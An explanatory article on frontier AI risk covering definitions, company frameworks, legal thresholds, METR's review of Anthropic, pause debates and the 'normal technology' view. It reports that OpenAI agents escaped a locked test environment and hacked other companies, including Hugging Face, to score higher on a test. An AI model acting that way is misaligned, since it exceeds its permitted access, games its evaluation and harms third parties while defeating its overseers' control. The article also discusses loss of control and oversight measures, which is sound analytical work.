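# Frontier AI risks: why risks from systems not yet built are taken seriously, and what makes some irreversible

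## What counts as a frontier risk

Frontier AI risks are severe harms that researchers, companies and governments expect mainly from AI systems more capable than those in use today. The usual examples are engineered epidemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train such a model on large amounts of text and other data, and it can then write, program, translate and plan without separate training for each task. The term entered public policy in 2023, and from the start people used it partly for systems that did not yet exist.

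OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used the most literal definition. In an October 2023 post, it described frontier models as ones that "will exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". By that definition, nobody had a frontier model at the time, including OpenAI. But OpenAI used the term loosely, since in the same post it also asked how dangerous frontier systems are "now". The company was announcing a new team, called Preparedness, to forecast and guard against catastrophic risks. It listed four kinds: individualised persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

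Three months earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had defined "frontier" by danger instead of novelty. Their definition covers foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model counts as frontier if it is highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon. They deliberately wrote "could" because many of the safeguards they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They did not think the models of mid-2023 had such abilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They excluded narrow models, even potentially lethal ones such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, because the harms are foreseeable and more targeted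 rules can deal with them. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into regulation.

The British government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November, preferred a relative standard. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit and not a statement of policy, applies the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This includes the best existing models, which OpenAI's wording had excluded, but not narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union kept the British standard but widened it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", which arguably includes the toxic-molecule program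 again.

### A boundary that moves

A definition that rests on "today's" models picks out different models every year. The British officials accounted for this in a companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by dating their description of what the term covered "as of October 2023". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of companies and institutes with some foreign contributors, sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power. In the report's definition, the boundary shifts with technical progress and with deployment conditions, such as the tools and permissions a model has. On that view, a model can cross the boundary without retraining when someone connects it to a laboratory robot or a company's servers.

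As the boundary moves, a risk can pass from speculative to present. A risk is speculative, whatever its size, if somebody can describe a causal path to the harm but nobody has observed a full instance of it. Cyberattack is the clearest case so far. In April 2025 OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in cybersecurity or biology. Sixteen months later it said it could not rule out that Astra, a newer model it had not yet released, had reached the higher of its two danger levels for cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model that reaches such a level supplies one missing step in the causal path, but the others (an attacker, a target, a failed defence) may still be missing.

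The World Internet Conference finds that misuse and crime, damage to the information people rely on, and failures of critical systems already cause real harm "to a considerable extent". It puts catastrophic and existential risks in a separate group because the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control belongs to the group of catastrophic and existential risks. In 2023, the British discussion paper called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", as quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*.

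A risk that first appears in frontier models may remain long after those models have been surpassed. If the best model of one year can help a novice make a weapon, a cheap model a few years later may be able to do the same while being nowhere near the best. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this, writing that once people know what kind of training produces a dangerous ability, it will be possible to identify training runs likely to produce it, even where the resulting model is not state of the art.

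### OpenAI's five criteria

No company can prepare for every harm that somebody is able to imagine. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April of that year, the company published five criteria for choosing the capabilities it would track most closely, test before releases and build safeguards for in advance. A risk has to meet all five:

- **Plausible.** "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm", and frontier AI must enable that pathway.
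- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) do not allow the outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost.
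- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

The first criterion requires a path by which the harm could occur. OpenAI does not ask how likely the harm is before it starts to track it, and it notes that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". The last criterion covers harms that are either sudden or irreversible. A sudden harm meets it even if people could later repair the damage, so a place on OpenAI's list does not show that a harm is irreversible.

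Biological weapons meet all five criteria for a frontier risk. A model could tutor a person with basic technical training and troubleshoot their work until they produced a working pathogen. To measure this risk, OpenAI tests its models on five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to release, including questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. At the most dangerous level, where a model helps an expert create a new agent comparable to the worst on the US government's list, the company expects that millions could die, with "few available societal safeguards". Its threshold for novices accounts for newness by comparing what they can do with the model against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The harm is irreversible because nobody can undo the deaths. Of the five criteria, measurability has the weakest support, since a model can answer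 troubleshooting questions well without enabling a novice to succeed in the laboratory. OpenAI itself calls its automated tests proxies, and provides for slower checks such as laboratory studies.

Persuasion does not meet the criteria, although it was first on the October 2023 list. OpenAI (2023) still tracked it on a four-step scale in the beta version of the framework, published that December. "Medium" meant content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "Critical" meant content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list, saying that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need answers from society as a whole. It did not say which criterion they fail, but it pointed to its definition of severe harm, which is most likely the one. It is easy to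 describe how persuasion could cause harm, and the beta scale was at least an attempt to measure the risk, but a manipulated election does not in itself kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion may also fail the fifth criterion, because influence usually builds up slowly and opponents have some chance to answer it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that no response by society could cope with persuasion at the "Critical" level, and that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". He accepted that work on the "Medium" level belongs elsewhere. His objection is sound for the top of the scale, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk somebody into a mass killing, which would be severe harm by OpenAI's own definition. Tracking would be one way to find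 out whether any model will reach that level.

Nuclear weapons are missing from the tracked list for a different reason. Their severity is undisputed, but OpenAI says it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting, so it placed them in a second group for further research. A risk's absence from the tracked list therefore does not mean that OpenAI considers it small. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the list is not final.

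### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have set a lower bar. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk". The European Union's AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose models use the term "systemic risk". A company that sells in both places needs a definition that works for both, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains one. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

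OpenAI's own framework sets its thresholds at "thousands of people" and "hundreds of billions of dollars", and the money figure in the legal definition is more than a hundred times lower. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would meet the legal definition, as OpenAI states it, but fall far short of the company's voluntary one. The two documents also differ in what they cover. For its legal duties, OpenAI lists four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. This last category brings back, as a legal requirement, much of what OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier under the name of persuasion. OpenAI describes its approach to the category as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will do more good than testing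 before it.

The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion measure the size of a single incident, so they could miss harm spread across ten thousand small frauds. They also don't account for whether the damage can be repaired. The World Internet Conference, writing analysis rather than law, defines catastrophic and existential risks as those whose consequences are "widespread and difficult to reverse".

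### Severe, uncertain, irreversible

These three words name separate properties, and each can occur without the other two. Debates about frontier AI often treat them as if they always occurred together.

A hurricane that flattens an evacuated coast is severe, but it is hardly uncertain for an insurer with long records of how often such storms strike, and the houses can be rebuilt with time and money. When a software company changes the tone of its chatbot, it may have no idea how customers will react, but the worst case is some irritation, and the company can restore the old version the next morning. A developer who publishes the weights of a small, harmless language model (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot get the file back once strangers have downloaded it. That loss of control is irreversible, but it is neither uncertain nor severe.

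Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on who suffers it. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but a society that lost millions of people to a pandemic might recover within a generation, as societies have after past plagues. After human extinction, nobody would be left to recover. Some cases between these are harder to classify, such as a political order that might kill nobody but would be too stable for later generations to change.

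The appropriate response depends on which of these properties a risk has. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, the World Internet Conference recommends prompt containment. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds that developers set in advance, and keeping the ability to shut a system down or return to an earlier version. Learning from accidents works well for frequent, fast-spreading harms but may come too late for widespread ones that are hard to reverse.

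*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk from international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the second definition for frontier AI because the aim is to protect life. But it requires a probability, and for systems that do not exist yet there is often no record from which to estimate one.

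Expected losses are much harder to estimate when the probability is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain attack would kill a million people. If its probability is known to be 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000, or 100 deaths a year, and a government can compare that with the cost of prevention. Now suppose that informed people can say only that the probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year. The expected loss is then anywhere from 10,000 deaths a year to one. Averaging the two extremes does not help much, because the evidence doesn't determine which average to use. The ordinary average is about 5,000 deaths a year, fifty times the geometric average of 100, which treats each factor of ten as an equal step.

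Frontier risks also include harms that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's beta framework set aside a line of work for these "unknown unknowns", which included a public contest to find overlooked dangers. The ten winning entries included interference with patients' medical doses and the use of radio frequencies to crash aircraft. But OpenAI reported that roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already on its list of risks.

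People can agree on these terms and still disagree about what to do. Some want safeguards in place before the dangerous systems exist. Others regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. A third group would prioritize the harms AI already causes, and a fourth thinks delay does more harm than it prevents. These groups disagree about how soon far more capable systems will arrive, which harms are irreversible, whether irreversibility justifies acting under uncertainty, and how much anyone can know about systems not yet built.

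## The case for acting before the dangerous systems exist

People who want safeguards early need not believe that dangerous systems are close. Their argument is about timing, and it has four premises:

1. AI capabilities may grow faster than the safeguards against their misuse or failure.
2. Safeguards take months or years to build.
3. Evidence of harm arrives late, sometimes only with the harm itself.
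4. Nobody can undo some of the harms.

If all four are true, a society that waits for proof may start on its defences too late and have no way to repair the damage. The conclusion depends on each premise. If safeguards took a week to build, governments could wait until an attack was imminent. If society could recover from every harm, it could learn from the first accident, as it did with cars and aircraft. The argument supports early work on safeguards, but it doesn't settle which ones, or whether companies should slow down while they build them.

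The growth in capabilities is the easiest part of the case to document. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed an update before the year was out. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and developers had achieved such gains largely without bigger training runs. They were less sure what the gains meant outside the tests, because real problems are messier than exam questions and people need time to work new tools into their jobs. Evidence of how a model affects society therefore tends to arrive more slowly than evidence of what it can do.

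Political institutions may be even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers can leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data, but they risk "entrenching ineffective interventions" if they act too early.

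The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a milder downside of acting early, that a measure "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Entrenchment is worse, because a rule can survive after everyone has seen that it's useless. Suppose a law required safety tests only for models whose training runs exceeded a certain size. If developers then found ways to improve models without bigger runs, as they did in 2025, officials would be testing the wrong models. The law could survive anyway, because companies would have built compliance departments around it and legislators might consider the problem solved.

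Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about waiting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that industries have exploited this before. In the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect profits. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious when a company demands more proof, but a weaker reason to think the proof exists. By 1965 doctors had years of data on smokers, while nobody has comparable data on losing control of AI.

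Casper and colleagues think regulation should first aim to make the risks easier to identify and study, and they list 15 goals that would help. This is probably the best near-term answer to the dilemma. A duty to report accidents, for example, produces evidence whichever side turns out to be right, and it does little damage if the danger never comes. However, it does not help with a harm that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

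### A worked example of lead time

A safeguard's lead time is the time between deciding to build it and finishing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard takes 18 months to build and there is a 30% chance that the dangerous capability arrives sooner. If work starts now, there is a 30% chance of a gap in which the capability exists and the safeguard does not. The gap would be shorter than 18 months because part of the work would already be done. For example, if the capability arrived after a year, the gap would last six months.

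If work starts only when somebody detects the capability, there will certainly be a gap, and it will last the full 18 months unless development stops. One company stopping might not be enough, because its rivals could reach the same capability in the meantime.

Starting now also has a drawback, because the early safeguard may be wasted or obsolete if the capability never arrives, or arrives in 20 years. The example therefore makes a strong case for early work on cheap safeguards but a weaker case for expensive ones, and a halt to AI development would be among the most expensive.

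Work on protections could also wait for a warning sign. If the protections take 18 months to build, a test that reliably showed the dangerous capability was 18 months away would leave just enough time, and nobody would have paid for protection against a remote danger. A warning only 12 months ahead would leave six months without protection. But tests measure capability, so the time a warning gives depends on the speed of progress. If progress doubled in speed, a warning designed to give 18 months would give nine.

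### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Many people who accept the four premises favour conditional commitments, in which a developer states in advance what safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. People with different forecasts can agree on such a rule. Someone who expects no dangerous model for 30 years can accept it because, if they are right, it will require little more than testing models during that time.

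OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing one. A Critical model could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it, presumably because someone could steal the model, or it could act on its own, before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

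OpenAI has also left itself room to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matters for the lead-time argument because stopping development is the only way to avoid a gap if a capability arrives before its safeguard.

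Defenders of the change argue that a company that stops alone may achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do, so all continue. A company that stopped would lose customers, staff and influence, and the dangerous capability would arrive anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer.

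This is a serious defence, but it leaves the commitment very weak. Significant leads are rare among the top AI companies, so a pledge that applies only to a company with such a lead may never apply. Companies are also most tempted to skip safeguards when competition is close, which is when a promise made in advance would be most useful. This might be a problem for governments to solve, since a law can bind every competitor at once.

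### What METR found at Anthropic

Even a company that intends to honour a threshold has to notice when it has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as Rodriguez described it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point where AI speeds up the company's AI research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have taken steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

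No instrument directly measures how much AI speeds up AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic used the survey because its models already scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

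Anthropic invited METR to look into the claim and gave it about 11 weeks with internal data and staff. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

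This case gives some support to people who favour thresholds. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, and METR agreed that it was low. Outsiders also got access to the company and published a conclusion that it had not reached. On the other hand, Anthropic had reviewed its own models and reported no crossing, and the public learned of the disagreement almost four months after the date in question. A delay like that would use up about a fifth of the 18 months in the lead-time example. Anthropic may have been working on the safeguards anyway, so the time lost could be smaller. But METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the remaining time may also be shorter than the company planned for.

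Outsiders cannot fully check who is right. METR disclosed in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report assessing Anthropic against its own policy.

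McCandlish's point about the roadmap is reasonable, and it shows a difficulty with this kind of oversight, since the evidence that would convince outsiders might also speed up the race. The usual solution is an inspector whom everyone trusts. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on their cooperation for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that one co-author of the research report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has since changed its rules to require recusal after such an offer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of a different part of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions that time.

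Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to treat their thresholds loosely. He thinks a company will move or find a way to ignore a threshold if the model that technically crosses it seems harmless, and will act as though an obviously risky model had crossed even if it technically falls short. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they believe a crossing "should not count". Such judgement may work well when the company is careful and the case is easy, but it gives outsiders little to rely on, and a conditional commitment is valuable largely because it lets them predict what the company will do.

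### Slowing down or stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a stronger conclusion from the same premises. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody should build an AI system much more capable than humanity until people know how to control it, and that nobody is close to knowing how.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would get no second try if they failed to control an AI able to overpower humanity. Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the cause. They can do this with today's AI because people survive the failures. Developers could test their methods of control on weaker systems for as long as they liked, but if those methods then failed on a system powerful enough to defeat everyone, nobody would be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back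 for repairs after launch, however well it did in tests on the ground.

On this view, conditional commitments address the wrong problem, because a threshold can only trigger a safeguard that somebody knows how to build. The safeguard in the lead-time example takes 18 months. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows how long it would take to build one for a superhuman system.

The strength of this argument depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI comes with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He would say that developers can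 learn to make those choices on models that are not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that what they learn has to work the first time, on a system unlike any they have practised on. Neither side can prove its case with existing systems, because they disagree about whether results from those systems carry over to dangerous ones.

Humanity's past survival does not settle whether waiting is safe either. A commenter in *On the adolescence of technology*, a forum thread about another of Amodei's essays, mocked his strategy as a hope that humanity will pull through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau. A record of survival may be weaker evidence than it looks, because only a species that has survived its close calls is around to count them. Another commenter doubted that this effect is real.

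#### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, support for slowing AI development grew inside AI companies. On 21 July, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

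The signatories wanted the US government to back joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request applies the lead-time argument to the means of slowing down. If a slowdown requires treaties, inspectors and ways of detecting secret training runs, a government that starts work on them in an emergency will not have them in time. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can support the request whether or not they think an immediate slowdown is needed. The letter required little of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it less surprising that both endorsed it.

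Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage. Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

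He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to employees', to check whether they were following their own safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but left the limits on speed to coordination with others.

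Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their faults would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do have faults worth studying. He thinks spending an extra year or two on making models safe before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against slowing down too early, and it also weakens the case for a permanent halt. If the most useful research needs models close to the dangerous ones, developers who stop far short of that point may learn little in the extra time.

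When Amodei published the essay, METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much faster the company was moving. Critics can fairly ask why a company that believes progress is too fast is speeding up. Amodei answers that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial position or the American lead, but he does not offer to slow down alone. In November he added that stopping or pausing altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe development was impossible.

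Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Amodei's position incomplete. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party, including China. If so, the objection to a pause is only about enforcement. If not, Amodei needs to show that the benefits and the prospects for safe development justify continuing. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it cannot. This second gap matters more, because keeping a promise to stop depends on recognising when to stop.

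### Enforcing a halt and ending it

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability. This poses practical problems, because someone has to measure capability, as METR tried to do at Anthropic, and the rule has to cover every developer who could reach the specified level.

Governments are not currently eager to try. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Amodei gave some grounds for this accusation. He wants China's cooperation on safety, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps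 to pace AI development* noted that he also wants tighter restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. A country is unlikely to accept inspections from rivals who say openly that they intend to stay ahead of it. The two governments have taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

A purely American law would be easier, but it could still take years. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog wrote that a bill would have to get through several committees in each chamber of Congress and win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the two chambers would have to reconcile their texts. The reader added that even a regulation issued under existing law could fail, because a company could sue and a single district judge could suspend it. Companies could agree among themselves more quickly, but competitors who jointly decide to hold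 back a product risk breaking antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for pauses that begin when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, identified this obstacle. It describes several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. The legal duty would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but it would require a law.

A badly designed pause could make things worse. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate chips. After the ban ended, progress could be far faster and the international race more intense than if there had been no ban. People might also conclude that those who called for the pause had "cried wolf", which would make another pause harder to obtain.

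Supporters of a slowdown can answer some of these objections. The AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules rather than wait for an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the "but China" objection manageable. If enforcement takes years to arrange, that is a reason to start now, as the letter's signatories asked. These answers support preparing for a worldwide halt, though they don't make an immediate one feasible.

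Ending a halt may be harder than starting it. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, called in November for a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) and security are in a much better place. That doesn't specify how much better they must be. Amodei's version would have outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken "adequate time" to make their models safe, but somebody would still have to define "adequate". Yudkowsky and Soares have the greatest difficulty, since they argue that no test on a weaker system can prove that a stronger one is safe. The proof would have to come largely from theory, and nobody can say when that theory will exist.

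People who favor halting AI development could reply that people often stop something dangerous without knowing when it will be safe to resume. In 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes without knowing how long the repairs would take, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. An open-ended halt can be the right decision. But the authorities already had a certification procedure that the repaired aircraft could pass, and no such procedure exists for AI systems more capable than the people who would examine them.

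## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The argument for early safeguards assumes that AI may change the world faster than people can prepare for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to take decades, which would leave time to adapt. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

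"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that earlier technologies are a good guide to how it will spread. A normal technology can still have large effects, and the paper counts electricity and the internet as examples. It presents its view as the median outcome, not a certainty, and doesn't try to predict what comes after it. The paper draws a comparison with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

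"AI as Normal Technology" also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a large gap in an argument about catastrophe, since an army at war may accept risks that a hospital would refuse.

### Why better AI takes time to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and workplaces, laws and habits change in response. A laboratory can make a breakthrough in a week, but the later stages take years. Because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, they believe their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

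Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis already made. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as judging criminal risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

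Learning from experience is also slower when the experience is dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved by using data from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough for the road.

Organisations change slowly even when safety is not at stake. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines. Counting the people who use AI can likewise overstate its impact. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey is too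 old to show how much people use AI today.

### Capability and power

A highly capable system may still have little power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and knowledge. An AI system might devise a brilliant investment strategy, but it cannot move a pension fund's money unless somebody gives it access to the accounts.

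The usual fear of superintelligence is that AI systems will become capable enough to acquire great power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who hold this fear tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, in the hope that a powerful system would at least have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop AI systems from acquiring that power, though they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

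They also expect AI to outclass people in fewer areas than its record in chess suggests, particularly if the people have AI to help them. They predict it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because an AI system that could talk its operators into anything could obtain access nobody meant to give it.

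### Control by ordinary means

To keep power out of the wrong hands, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on methods that engineers already use. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices could take several precautions that don't depend on the agent having good intentions. It could let the agent see only the accounts it needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. A circuit breaker could stop all payments above a daily limit, and a one-day delay would let staff reverse a mistake. Monitoring would alert staff to unusual payments as they happened, and auditors could check the whole system before launch and at intervals afterwards.

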